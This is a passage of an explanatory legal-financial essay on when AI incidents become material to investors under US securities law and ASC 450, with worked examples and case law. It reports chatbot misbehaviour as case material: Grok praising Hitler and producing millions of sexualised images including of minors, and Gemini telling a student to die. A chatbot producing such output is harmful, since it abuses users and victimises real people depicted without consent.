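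Both decisions also came at an early stage, when a judge may reject a claim as immaterial only if reasonable minds could not differ. Neither court found that the information was material. The factors can also favour the company. In 2015 the same appeals court relied on them when it upheld the dismissal of a suit against the Royal Bank of Scotland, according to Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Suit on Materiality Grounds* (2015).

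### A faulty assistant that costs $60 million

Suppose the example company's assistant miscalculates customers' bills for three weeks. The company fixes the fault, pays $60 million in refunds and records them correctly. Its disclosure committee follows *Ganino* and compares the refunds with several figures.

| Measure | Amount | $60 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 billion | 0.15% |
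| Annual pre-tax income | $8 billion | 0.75% |
| Pre-tax income in an average quarter | $2 billion | 3% |

All three results are below 5%. If the customers stay, nobody has broken a law or a contract, and the company has not missed a forecast, the incident is probably immaterial. Changing just one of these facts can change that answer.

**The assistant is the main growth product.** Suppose investors expect revenue to grow by $2 billion next year, with $1.2 billion of that from the assistant. If the fault damages customers' trust enough that the assistant stops growing, the company will lose only 3% of its present revenue but 60% of its expected growth. An investor who bought the shares for that growth would very probably want to know. The committee should check whether customers are cancelling or delaying purchases. If they took their refunds and kept buying, the incident is still probably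 immaterial, even though the product is important.

**A regulator opens a case.** The refunds are still $60 million, but they may no longer be the largest cost, so the committee needs to find out what the regulator could do. If it can impose at most a $10 million fine, the total rises to $70 million, or less than 0.9% of annual pre-tax income, and the answer probably stays the same. If it could order the company to withdraw the assistant, the company could lose all of the assistant's revenue, and the matter could easily be material. The company must then consider how likely that order is, as it must when deciding how much money to set aside for lawsuits.

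SEC staff say that managers' intent does not make a misstatement material but can be significant evidence that it is. If managers falsify a figure to reach a profit target, they presumably believe that investors care about the difference. The case for materiality is therefore much stronger if executives knew about the billing fault and held back the refunds until after the quarter ended. If engineers had reported the fault and managers had honestly judged it minor, their knowledge would be weak evidence that it mattered to investors. That knowledge could still increase the cost of the incident, because customers who sue may win more from a company that ignored a warning. It would also help a plaintiff prove scienter.

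Some reformers would pay more attention to the kind of incident from the start. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, and its examples include errors that require "widespread customer remediation". The billing fault seems to fit that description. But if the example company had to report every such error, investors would receive many reports of problems costing less than 1% of its income.

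### The same refund at a smaller company

The materiality standard is specific to each company. John White, a former director of the SEC division that reviews company filings, made this point to an SEC advisory committee in March 2024, according to Thomson Reuters.

Suppose a developer with annual pre-tax income of $100 million pays the same $60 million in refunds. The refunds equal 60% of its annual income and would turn an average quarter's $25 million profit into a $35 million loss, so no committee could reasonably call the incident immaterial.

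The 5% line is $5 million for this developer and $400 million for the example company. The developer would have to take an incident between those figures seriously, while the larger company could provisionally treat it as minor. A smaller company usually has fewer customers, so its refunds would often be smaller too. If they shrank in proportion to its income, they would be $750,000, still 0.75% of income. But some costs do not shrink with the company's size, such as the compensation for one person's death or the bill for investigating a serious fault.

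Securities law may produce the least disclosure about the companies whose AI systems reach the most people. An incident at a large company can affect millions of users yet cost only a tiny part of the company's income. *Litwin* partly remedies this by letting investors argue that a problem was important to a key part of the business. It helps them much less if the AI product is a minor part of the business.

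### What a share-price movement can prove

Investors who sue often cite a fall in the share price as evidence that the news was material. The federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware goes further and treats the lack of a fall as proof that the news was immaterial. It reasons that in an efficient market, important information changes the price almost immediately.

In *Oran v. Stafford* (2000), the Third Circuit applied this rule to American Home Products, which sold two weight-loss drugs. In March 1997, doctors told the company that they had found damaged heart valves in 17 people who had taken a combination containing one of the drugs. The company and the doctors published the evidence on 8 July, by which time one clinic had 24 cases. Over the next four days, the shares rose $3. The court therefore held that the company's earlier failure to disclose these cases was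 immaterial as a matter of law.

The company withdrew the drugs in September, after a survey found abnormal valves in 92 of 291 users, and later agreed to a $4.4 billion settlement with people who had taken them. The settlement suggests that investors can fail to react to an early warning of a very large cost, though it does not prove that the July news was material, because courts judge materiality without hindsight. The court also reasoned that further case reports would have added little because they were not statistically significant. In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected statistical significance as a requirement for materiality.

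The Third Circuit has kept to its test even when the market reacted late. The drugmaker Merck's share price did not fall when the company partly disclosed a questionable accounting practice, but it dropped two months later when a newspaper reported the full financial impact. The court still held that the original disclosure was immaterial, according to Lexplug's *In Re Merck & Co. Securities Litigation*. In another case, the court wrote less firmly that a lack of market impact "may indicate" immateriality, Mondaq reports.

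Other courts reject the strict test. In *Ganino*, the trial judge had relied on Citizens' share price not moving in August 1997, when the company disclosed the fees. The Second Circuit answered that the price might have fallen in May, when analysts first reported weak earnings, and that the market might already have absorbed the bad news by August. *'America West' Rejects Strict Standard On Stock Price Effect* (Findlay, Garcia and Phillips, 2003) explains that the appeals court covering California, where many AI developers are based, also refused to require an immediate fall.

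In the bulletin, SEC staff call the expected market reaction "too blunt an instrument to be depended on" by itself, but they tell managers who expect a large reaction to take it into account. They also say a misstatement can be material even if managers expect no reaction. This advice is more useful to a disclosure committee than the Third Circuit's test, because the committee has to decide before the market has seen the news. Strauss and colleagues point out that share prices cannot reveal inadequate disclosure, because they reflect only information the market already has.

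After news of an incident is out, economists use an event study to estimate its effect on the share price. They estimate how much the shares would have moved that day without the news, based on the movements of the market and the industry, and subtract that from the actual change. They then check whether the remainder is too large to be ordinary daily variation.

Suppose the example company's shares fall 4% on the day it announces a model failure, and movements in the market and in rivals' shares explain 2 percentage points of that. The remaining 2% is worth $4 billion. If the company's own news typically moves its shares by about 1.5% a day, the usual 95% test would require an unexplained fall of about 2.9%, or almost $6 billion. The study would find no statistically significant effect, even though investors may have marked the company down by $4 billion because of the failure. A loss equal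 to the $60 million refund, or 0.03% of market value, would be far too small to detect.

Significant price movements are also rare. Dunshee and Mezrahi, a corporate lawyer and the head of a firm that sells this kind of analysis, describe a review of 777,140 events at 4,661 listed companies. The price moved significantly in 5.41% of cases when a company announced an event in both a press release and an SEC filing, 2.15% when it used only a filing, and 1.66% when it used only a press release. A test at the 95% confidence level can flag up to one day in twenty by chance, so some of these movements probably had nothing to do with the announcements.

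Even a large and significant fall in market value may have several causes. On 8 February 2023, Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its new chatbot, Bard, made a mistake in an advertisement. Asked what the James Webb Space Telescope had discovered, Bard suggested that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004. In *A robot's $100 billion error*, Bove (2023) linked the fall to this mistake.

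Investors had other reasons to sell that day. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger also blame a company event that morning, where Google did not explain how or when it would add Bard to its search engine. A day earlier, Microsoft had shown a version of Bing that used ChatGPT's technology and was already available to the public. Microsoft's shares rose about 3% on the day Alphabet's fell. An analyst they quote saw the wrong answer as one sign that Google was rushing to catch up.

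The mistake had almost no direct cost, so a committee that counted only refunds and repairs would have estimated the loss at close to zero. It mattered to investors because of what it suggested about Google's ability to defend its search business. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion loss it caused. An event study could remove the effect of the wider market, but it could not easily separate the effect of the mistake from that of the disappointing presentation, because the mistake came to light just before the presentation began.

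## Weighing an outcome that is still uncertain

A disclosure committee often has to judge an AI incident before anyone knows its consequences. It may not know whether a fault will drive away a third of the customers, or whether a regulator will ban the product. Courts apply the probability-magnitude test in such cases, under which even an unlikely event can be material if its effect on the company would be large enough.

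### The first drill hole at Texas Gulf Sulphur

The test comes from the Second Circuit's *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968). In November 1963 Texas Gulf, a mining company, drilled its first hole on a piece of land near Timmins, Ontario. The core showed copper and zinc along about 600 feet, and the company's own experts had never heard of a comparable first hole. The president ordered the exploration team to keep the result secret, even from other directors, while the company bought the surrounding land.

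By the end of March, several insiders and people they had allegedly tipped off had raised their combined holding from 1,135 shares to 8,235. They had also bought 12,300 calls, which are options to buy shares at a fixed price. On 16 April 1964 the company announced that it had found at least 25 million tons of ore. Its shares rose from about $17 when drilling began to $58 by mid-May.

The trial judge excused the purchases made before 9 April, by which time further holes had confirmed the find. He thought one hole too "remote" from a working mine to be material, and the defendants' experts agreed that a single core does not establish an ore body. The appeals court accepted the facts but held that he had misunderstood the law. Judge Waterman wrote that materiality depends "at any given time" on balancing an event's "indicated probability" against its "anticipated magnitude", in light of the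 company's activity as a whole. The chance of a mine was "more than marginal" and the mine would be vast, so the first core was material months before anyone could be sure there was an ore body.

Waterman also relied on the insiders' own trading, which he called the only truly objective evidence of how much the discovery mattered. Some of them had never before bought calls, or even Texas Gulf shares. A court could similarly infer that an unpublished test report mattered if an AI developer's executives sold shares just after reading it.

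### The merger talks in Basic v. Levinson

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the test nationwide authority in *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988). Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From September 1976, its directors and officers discussed a possible merger with Combustion Engineering. In October 1977, Basic's president told a newspaper that the company was not negotiating a merger. In late 1978, the company twice said it knew of nothing that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. That December, the board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold for about $20 to $30 a share after the first denial sued.

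Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two companies agree in principle on price and structure. The Third Circuit already used this rule. The rule's defenders said that news of early talks might mislead investors because such talks often collapse, that secrecy protects the negotiations, and that managers need a clear cutoff.

Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, rejected all three. He quoted another court's complaint that the first reason "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot grasp that a deal may fail. Secrecy may affect when a company has to speak, but not whether investors would find the information important. As for the clear line, a rule that depends on a single fact will always cover too much or too little. The reasoning about secrecy also applies to a developer that has found a flaw in its model and fears that publicity would help attackers. That fear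 may justify a delay where the law allows one, but it does not make the flaw immaterial.

Falsely denying merger talks does not make them material. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in *Basic*, rejecting the appeals court's contrary view, because a false statement about something unimportant is not securities fraud. If a developer falsely denies that its chatbot swore at one customer, investors probably have no claim. A company that wants to say nothing can answer "no comment", which the Court treated as generally equivalent to silence.

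The Court then adopted Waterman's balance of probability and magnitude for merger talks. To assess probability, it said, a court looks for evidence of interest at the highest levels of the companies, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers, and negotiations between the principals. To assess magnitude, a court considers the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. No single fact short of completing the deal is necessary or sufficient to make the talks material.

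For an AI incident, evidence of probability might be that engineers can reproduce the fault, a rival has had the same failure, or the board has postponed a launch. Evidence of magnitude might include the product's revenue, customers' rights to cancel, and the penalties a regulator can impose.

Blackmun also endorsed an earlier judge's remark that a takeover is the most important event in a small company's life, "to wit, its death". Takeover talks can therefore become material early, even though most fail. He cited several decisions as consistent with his approach, including one that found talks material because the merger promised a very large rise in earnings per share, though it was still less than probable, and another that found mere "overtures" immaterial.

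The justices did not set a percentage, and they quoted an advisory committee's view that nobody can reduce materiality to "a numerical formula". They left the lower courts to decide whether Basic's talks were material. They said they were not addressing other kinds of uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts, but the Court later applied the same definition of materiality to reports of drug side effects in *Matrixx v. Siracusano*.

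### Two risks with the same expected loss

A committee can apply the test roughly by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size and comparing the result, the expected loss, with the size of the company. Courts do not require this calculation and have set no figure at which an expected loss becomes material, but it can help the committee catch a careless judgement.

Suppose the example company faces two risks. It has an 80% chance of having to pay $500 million to customers of a faulty product, and a 2% chance of losing $20 billion because someone uses its model to cause a disaster.

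| | 80% chance of losing $500 million | 2% chance of losing $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (p × m) | $400 million | $400 million |
| Expected loss as a share of annual pre-tax income ($8 billion) | 5% | 5% |
| Expected loss as a share of market value ($200 billion) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Actual loss, if it happens, as a share of annual pre-tax income | 6.25% | 250% |
| Actual loss, if it happens, as a share of market value | 0.25% | 10% |
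| Most likely result | The company pays $500 million | The company loses nothing |

An expected loss of $400 million reaches the accountants' 5% rule of thumb if the committee compares it with income, but looks trivial compared with market value. Market value is arguably the better comparison for a one-off loss, because a share price reflects many years of future income. Waterman's phrase about the company's whole activity does not specify which to use.

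The two risks may also need different answers. The $500 million payment would take 25% of an average quarter's pre-tax income, so the company would probably miss its forecast. Investors who rely on that forecast would want to know about the risk, but the worst case would barely change what the company is worth. The committee can treat this risk much like a known loss and apply the qualitative factors.

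The $20 billion loss probably won't happen. If it did, it would equal two and a half years of pre-tax income. The company might have to borrow heavily or cut research, and might lose customers as a result, so the full damage could exceed $20 billion. A person with most of their savings in the company would worry about this more than the expected loss suggests. A fund with small stakes in hundreds of companies might regard the two risks as equal. Courts have not said which of these two investors is the "reasonable investor", although the Second Circuit held that speculators deserve the same protection as cautious investors.

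The committee should also ask what investors already assume, because materiality depends on the total mix of information. If they put the chance of the disaster at 1%, learning that it is 2% adds only $200 million to the loss they expect. If they think the chance is close to zero, the same news adds almost the full $400 million.

### When the probability is a guess

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses. Nobody has comparable records for disasters involving frontier models, so an estimate of 2% might easily be ten times too high or too low.

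| True probability of the $20 billion loss | Expected loss | Share of annual pre-tax income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $40 million | 0.5% |
| 2% | $400 million | 5% |
| 20% | $4 billion | 50% |

The answer ranges from clearly minor to very probably material. The $500 million risk is much less sensitive to the probability estimate, because its probability is already 80%. Even if the payment were certain, the expected loss would rise by only a quarter, from $400 million to $500 million.

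Taking the middle figure does not solve the problem. If the committee considers all three probabilities equally plausible, their average is 7.4%, and the expected loss is almost $1.5 billion. Suppose it instead gives the 20% figure one chance in twenty, the 2% figure nine, and the 0.2% figure ten. The average is then 2%, but half of that comes from the 20% figure. The committee should therefore spend most of its time on the evidence for the highest estimate and on whether further testing could rule it out.

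The company can also work backwards from an expected loss of 5% of annual income to the probability that would produce it. That probability is 2% for a $20 billion loss and 0.2% for a loss of the company's entire $200 billion value. Engineers who cannot give a precise probability may still be able to say whether it is above or below one of these figures.

If the company has to disclose, it need not publish a probability it doesn't trust. Waterman wrote that insiders have to disclose basic facts, not their "educated guesses or predictions". A developer could describe what a test found and what steps it has taken in response, and let investors estimate the probability themselves.

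### Whether a very unlikely catastrophe is material

The remark about a company's death is the first argument for treating a remote catastrophe as material, since a small probability may be enough when the possible loss is the whole company. The Department of Justice likewise saw no sound reason to think that investors care only about harms that are almost certain. Managers are also poorly placed to dismiss a risk on investors' behalf, because they may be too optimistic about their own product and may lose pay or status if they report a problem.

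Critics can object that this test would require companies to disclose almost everything. A large company might lose its main data centre to a fire, lose its only chip supplier in a war, or employ a saboteur. Suppose the example company lists fifty such risks, each with a 0.2% chance per year of destroying it. Each risk would reach the 5% line, so investors would face the "avalanche of trivial information" that the Court warned of in *TSC*. The list would also imply a nearly 10% chance of ruin every year, which is hard to reconcile with a $200 billion valuation. Many of the estimates would have to be too high, and a plaintiff could choose equally inflated ones after a disaster.

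This objection is weaker than it looks, partly because shareholders can normally lose no more than the value of their shares, however many people a disaster harms. For the example company, then, m is at most $200 billion. At a probability of one in 10,000, the expected loss is at most $20 million, or 0.25% of annual pre-tax income. The cap also means the test gives no extra weight to a disaster that would kill millions. If the disaster would ruin every other company too, an investor could not escape it by selling these shares, and might have little reason to treat it as a fact about this company.

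A company does not have to disclose information just because it is material, and Item 303's "reasonably likely" threshold leaves out remote trends. Facebook had warned of bloated filings, but the Department of Justice says the company acknowledged that they had not appeared, even though courts had long allowed the kind of claim it was fighting. The concern about bloated filings still applies mainly to the risk factors section and to public offerings, where a company has to decide which risks to describe.

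Specific evidence is the best way to tell which risks are worth describing. Any mining company might find a great mine, but Texas Gulf had 600 feet of rich drill core. Similarly, investors know that any frontier model might help someone cause a disaster. If a developer learns that its own model has an unusual and dangerous weakness, its evidence is closer to Texas Gulf's, and the case for materiality is much stronger.

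### How accountants grade a possible loss

Accountants use a different test for lawsuits and similar claims, found in Topic 450 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 450). The Codification contains the rules US companies follow in their financial statements. A loss contingency is an existing situation that may already have caused a loss, where future events will determine whether it did. The standard sorts these losses into three grades of likelihood without giving percentages, but Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* gives the figures accountants use in practice.

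| Grade | Meaning | Figure used in practice | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Likely to occur | At least 70% | Records the loss as an expense if it can reasonably estimate the amount, and otherwise discloses it |
| Reasonably possible | More than remote but less than likely | Between 10% and 70% | Discloses the nature of the case and the possible loss or range, or says that it cannot estimate one |
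| Remote | A slight chance | 10% or less | Usually nothing, unless silence would make the accounts misleading |

Suppose the example company's two risks are lawsuits over past events. The 80% risk is probable, so the company records the most likely loss, $500 million, rather than the expected loss of $400 million. If it could estimate only a range of $100 million to $500 million, with no figure more likely than another, it would record $100 million and disclose that it might lose up to $400 million more. The 2% risk is remote, so the company would usually disclose nothing under ASC 450, even though the suit could cost $20 billion.

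ASC 450 can require disclosure before *Basic* would. A lawsuit with a 15% chance of costing $1 billion has an expected loss of $150 million, or 1.9% of the company's annual pre-tax income, which a committee might call immaterial under the probability-magnitude test. But the loss is reasonably possible, and SEC staff expect disclosure when the largest reasonably possible loss is material, without reducing it to reflect its probability. Here that loss is the full $1 billion, or 12.5% of annual pre-tax income. The company must also keep disclosing a material contingency in its quarterly accounts even if little has changed since the year end, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel (2005).

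In other cases, the accounting duty arises later or not at all. A lawsuit with a 9% chance of costing $20 billion is remote by the usual figure, but its expected loss is $1.8 billion, or 22.5% of annual income. If nobody has shown any awareness of a possible claim, ASC 450 requires disclosure only if a claim is probable and an unfavourable outcome is at least reasonably possible. A developer that privately discovers its chatbot has given thousands of people harmful advice may therefore have nothing to report in its accounts for some time, although the discovery could already be material under *Basic*.

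ASC 450 also excludes losses from events that have not happened yet. Deloitte explains that a company with a fleet of vehicles cannot record an expense for future accidents, even if it can estimate their cost. Likewise, a developer cannot record an expense for harm its model may cause next year, or for a law that legislators have proposed but not enacted.

Companies may be tempted to call a loss remote or impossible to estimate until they settle. In 2004 Scott Taub, then the SEC's deputy chief accountant, said he was surprised by how often companies record no loss right up until they announce a large settlement. He said investors should not first hear of an event from several years ago when the company records a material expense for it.

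### Redoing the balance as an incident unfolds

Because the balance applies "at any given time", a committee has to repeat it whenever it learns something important. Suppose a customer tells the example company that its coding agent has left a security hole in the customer's software. The probabilities and costs below are the committee's own estimates.

| Stage | What the committee believes | Expected loss | Share of annual pre-tax income |
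|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 5% chance of a widespread fault that would cost $2 billion | $100 million | 1.25% |
| Cause found | A faulty update reached most customers, so the chance of the $2 billion loss is now 60% | $1.2 billion | 15% |
| Regulator involved | A 10% chance of a ban that would cost a further $10 billion | $2.2 billion | 27.5% |
| Incident resolved | The repair works, the regulator takes no action, and the final cost is $300 million | $300 million | 3.75% |

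After the first report, the incident is probably immaterial. The committee should still stop insiders from trading, ask engineers to look for other cases, and decide when to meet again. It should also check whether anyone is about to praise the agent's security in public.

Finding the cause mainly changes the probability of a large loss. Here it makes one more likely than not, so the committee should probably treat the incident as material from that day, without waiting for customers to leave. If the hole had instead come from an unusual setting that only one customer used, the chance of a $2 billion loss might have fallen to 0.1%, and the expected loss to $2 million.

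The regulator's involvement mainly changes the magnitude of the possible outcome, because the regulator may have powers that customers lack. A first letter from the regulator does not automatically make an incident material, and the committee should find out how often the regulator has imposed bans. The accountants separately assess whether the regulator will probably bring a claim and, if so, whether the company will probably lose. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company should disclose the matter without recording an expense.

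Good news can be material too. The shareholders in *Basic* complained that they had sold for too little because they did not know about the merger talks, and the people who sold to Texas Gulf's insiders missed a much larger rise. If the example company has told investors about a possible ban and then learns privately that the regulator will take no action, its executives should not buy shares until the public knows.

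At each stage the committee should record the date, the facts it had and the reasons for its estimates. A court is supposed to judge the decision on what the company knew at the time, and a dated record makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue from hindsight.

Anything the company publishes during an investigation needs the same care with dates. On Sunday, 12 April 1964, Texas Gulf issued a press release to quell rumours of a copper strike, calling its drilling inconclusive. The release purported to give the position on that day, but the executive who drafted it had results only up to Friday evening. Experts for the SEC later calculated that the company had by then found at least 6.2 million tons of ore, which the company's experts disputed. The trial judge cleared the company over the release, but the Second Circuit overturned that decision and told him to reconsider it. A developer that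 comments during an investigation should first get the latest results from its engineers, and should state the time up to which its information is current.

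## Judging chatbot misbehaviour the public has already seen

When a chatbot abuses or misleads its users, investors often read about it before the company's disclosure committee meets. The company may later argue that it had nothing left to disclose. Courts accept this argument only for facts that investors actually knew. Investors seldom know how often the failure happens, what causes it, or what it will cost.

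### The truth-on-the-market defence

A company accused of hiding a fact can answer that the market already knew it, a defence called truth on the market. The defence follows from the total-mix test, because repeating a well-known fact does not significantly alter the information investors have. It can also defeat the presumption that investors relied on a false statement by relying on the share price, because the statement did not distort a price that already reflected the truth.

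Some publicity is not enough to cure a misleading statement. In *Ganino*, the case about Citizens' delayed fees, the Second Circuit required the true information to reach the public with enough intensity and credibility to counterbalance the misleading statement. The judges added that whether this has happened depends so much on the facts that a court should rarely dismiss a complaint on that ground. In 1993, the same court considered a proxy statement in which International Paper had praised its environmental record despite having pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The company pointed out that newspapers had covered the crimes, but the court held that sporadic news reports did not cure a misleading document that the company itself had sent to shareholders.

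A 1989 ruling about Apple is the most useful precedent for AI products. Apple had promoted its new Lisa computer, which then sold badly. The federal appeals court covering California held that most of Apple's optimistic statements had not misled the market, because at least twenty press articles had described the risks. But Apple had also said that the Lisa's disk drive had undergone extensive testing, although internal tests had found it slow and unreliable. The press did not know about those results, so the court let the claims about the drive continue.

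Suppose a video of the example company's chatbot praising a massacre reaches 50 million people.

| | What investors know | What only the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | It happened once | Logs show similar answers in one of every 2,000 conversations, or about a million a month |
| Cause | Some kind of error | The fault lies in the chatbot's memory feature, which engineers can switch off but not repair |
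| Prior knowledge | Nothing | Testers reported the fault four months earlier |
| Cost | A week of bad publicity | Switching off the feature would endanger $900 million of yearly subscriptions |

The public has already seen the video, so the defence would cover it but not the $900 million, which is 2.25% of the company's revenue and could be over 11% of its pre-tax income if costs stayed the same. The company would still need a reason to disclose that figure, and executives often create one by what they say in the first hours. If the chief executive calls the video "an isolated error", for example, investors can sue over that statement.

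The effect of publicity also depends on when a shareholder bought. Those who buy after the story breaks will struggle to argue that the company hid the misbehaviour from them, but those who bought earlier can use the story to show when the truth came out and how far the price fell.

### Facts that point towards materiality

Most embarrassing chatbot answers cost a company almost nothing. A committee should look for facts that make a particular one different:

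- The failure keeps happening. A second or third episode suggests that the company cannot control the product, and investors may start to doubt its assurances about everything else.
- The company chose the behaviour. Engineers can fix a mistake without hurting sales, but removing a feature that attracts customers may reduce revenue. A deliberate choice also makes it harder to deny knowledge of the risk.
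- Regulators act. A request for information matters less than a formal investigation, and both matter less than an order to change or withdraw the product.
- The company loses a market, because a government blocks the product or an app store removes it. The committee can then measure the revenue at stake.
- Customers or advertisers leave. This is the most direct evidence of financial harm, and often only the company can see it at first.

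None of these is sufficient alone. A country that blocks a chatbot may supply 0.1% of its revenue.

### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot that xAI builds into the social network X, has a long record of public failures. In May 2025 it raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In late 2025 and early 2026, users had it edit photographs of women, and sometimes minors, to show them in underwear or degrading poses. Satter, Wang and Dastin (2026) report that one group of researchers estimated it made about 3 million sexualised images. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so anyone who bought SpaceX shares that June also acquired a stake in Grok's owner.

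SpaceX devoted a paragraph of its IPO prospectus, *Space Exploration Technologies*, as amended on 3 June 2026, to two of Grok's modes. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* explains that "Spicy" lets users generate sexual images and videos, and "Unhinged" gives the chatbot a combative personality. SpaceX told investors that it had designed such modes to be "more candid, direct, or less reserved" and warned that they carried heightened risks, including nonconsensual imagery, lawsuits, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where it could sell its products. It did not say that Spicy mode had produced the images behind the scandal.

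SpaceX was more definite about the investigations, saying that authorities in the United States and abroad were examining allegations that people had used its AI products to create nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised content depicting children. It named an Irish privacy inquiry, opened in February 2026, into how Grok processes Europeans' personal data. Satter and colleagues list other investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California, and French prosecutors had summoned SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, who did not appear.

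SpaceX also warned in its prospectus of "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", but did not name the markets in that passage. Brazil blocked X in 2024 after the company defied a judge's order unrelated to Grok's images. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok itself over the images. To judge how serious the warning was, an investor would need to know which kind of loss SpaceX meant and how much revenue it cost.

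The evidence about customers is mixed. Subscription revenue from Grok and X rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, at the height of the scandal, according to Wired's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the same quarter. SpaceX called the fall temporary and attributed it to an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. That explanation would be a half-truth like the ones alleged against CVS if many advertisers had left because of the images, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

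Grok accounts for little of SpaceX's revenue. Wired reports that it had 1.9 million paying subscribers at the end of March and that US subscriptions start at $10 a month. At that price, subscribers would pay $228 million a year, or 1.2% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. The whole AI segment, which includes X, supplied 17% of revenue. However, SpaceX told investors that it expected AI to be one of its two main sources of revenue growth in the near term. Under *Litwin*, that makes trouble in the segment harder to dismiss as small. SpaceX could reply that much of the growth will come from renting out data centres. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $15 billion a year for access to them, and those payments do not depend on Grok's reputation.

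The images and their consequences were probably material by the time of the IPO. The failures had recurred, the company had chosen to offer looser modes, and regulators in several countries had acted. Truth on the market would have been a weak reason to leave them out. SpaceX's shares had no public market price before June to reflect the news, and buyers could not learn from press coverage what was in the company's own records.

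### How much of the $530 million concerns Grok

At the end of 2025, SpaceX recorded $530 million for lawsuits across the whole company that met the test in ASC 450, meaning that it would probably lose them and could reasonably estimate the cost. SpaceX did not say how much of the sum, if any, was for Grok.

The dates suggest that Grok's share was small. The prospectus describes three suits over the images, all filed after the balance sheet date. Two are proposed class actions in California, filed on 23 January and 16 March 2026, and the city of Baltimore filed the third on 24 March. SpaceX finished the accounts on 30 March, so accounting rules would still have required it to include a probable loss from images made in 2025 if it could estimate the amount. But few companies can estimate the cost of a class action within weeks of its filing, and SpaceX said it would defend these cases vigorously.

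Older disputes could account for much of the $530 million. A jury found that Twitter, now X, had infringed a video-sharing patent, and the award with interest came to $172 million. The European Commission fined X and related parties €120 million (about $140 million) over matters including its blue checkmarks. SpaceX is contesting both. If it had set aside the full amount for each, the two would make up nearly three-fifths of the total, but it did not say that it had.

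Some press coverage implied a closer link. Wired's subheading said SpaceX had set the money aside "in part" because of the complaints about Grok, but the article itself said only that some of the losses "could" stem from them. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reports that the total had fallen to $354 million by August. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, lists the Grok suits among privacy and patent cases that SpaceX described in the same quarterly report. The total would also fall if SpaceX paid an unrelated claim, so the drop does not show that the Grok cases became less dangerous.

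The reserve is therefore a poor measure of how much the images matter to investors. SpaceX included the Grok suits among significant matters that "could have a material impact" on its results, and it said it could not estimate the possible loss for cases outside the reserve. That loss could depend heavily on the number of images. If a court awarded $1,000 per image, an amount chosen only for illustration, SpaceX would owe $3 billion for 3 million images, or 16% of its 2025 revenue, but $30 million for 30,000 images. SpaceX can judge much better than outside researchers which count is closer to the truth.

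### What critics said SpaceX had left out

On 16 June 2026, four days after SpaceX's shares began trading, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, complained to the SEC about the prospectus. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC objected that SpaceX had not mentioned that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, or that Musk said in a March post that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that these events should have led SpaceX to consider whether xAI's assets had lost value, and that the prospectus did not discuss any such test.

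SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Government, and the SEC declined to comment on a specific company. SpaceX partly addressed the issue in its prospectus, which warned that "continued turnover" could hurt morale and create other problems as it expanded its AI business. Musk's post was public, so the truth-on-the-market defence would cover the post itself, but not necessarily the reasons for the departures or their effect on the next model. If the founders' exit had delayed that model by a year, investors would have learned very little from a general warning about turnover.

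The complaint about asset values could involve a large sum, because SpaceX's accounts at the end of 2025 included $11.3 billion of goodwill for the AI segment. Goodwill is the amount by which the price of acquired businesses exceeded the value of their identifiable assets. Staff departures do not prove that this goodwill had lost value. SOC owns no SpaceX shares, so it cannot sue as an investor, but that does not affect whether its argument is right.

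Other critics focused on safety. Wired reports that in the week SpaceX made its prospectus public, a group of nonprofits warned that xAI's poor safety record could become a liability for shareholders. A critic could add that SpaceX's warnings about Grok's modes and faulty output list kinds of harmful content but don't describe Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025. That omission probably made little difference, because the episode had received worldwide coverage. Critics would have a stronger case if SpaceX had withheld its own count of such failures, or evidence that its fixes were not working.

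### Why one threatening reply from Gemini was probably immaterial

In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults. The chatbot called the student a burden on society and wrote "Please die". CBS News reported the exchange, and the story spread around the world. Google said the reply was nonsensical and broke its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones.

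The reply could have been dangerous to a person in distress, but it is very hard to call it material to Alphabet's investors. Alphabet earned about $120 billion before tax in 2024, so a loss would have needed to reach about $6 billion to meet the 5% rule of thumb. Even a $100 million settlement would have been less than 0.1% of that income.

An incident's size does not by itself determine whether it is material. Bard's one wrong answer in 2023 cost Google almost nothing directly, but it may still have affected Alphabet's shares. Investors were then asking whether Google could compete with ChatGPT. By late 2024 they knew that every chatbot sometimes produces strange or vile text, so they learned little about Google's prospects from Gemini's reply. No regulator had withdrawn Gemini from a market because of the reply, and there was no sign that customers were leaving.

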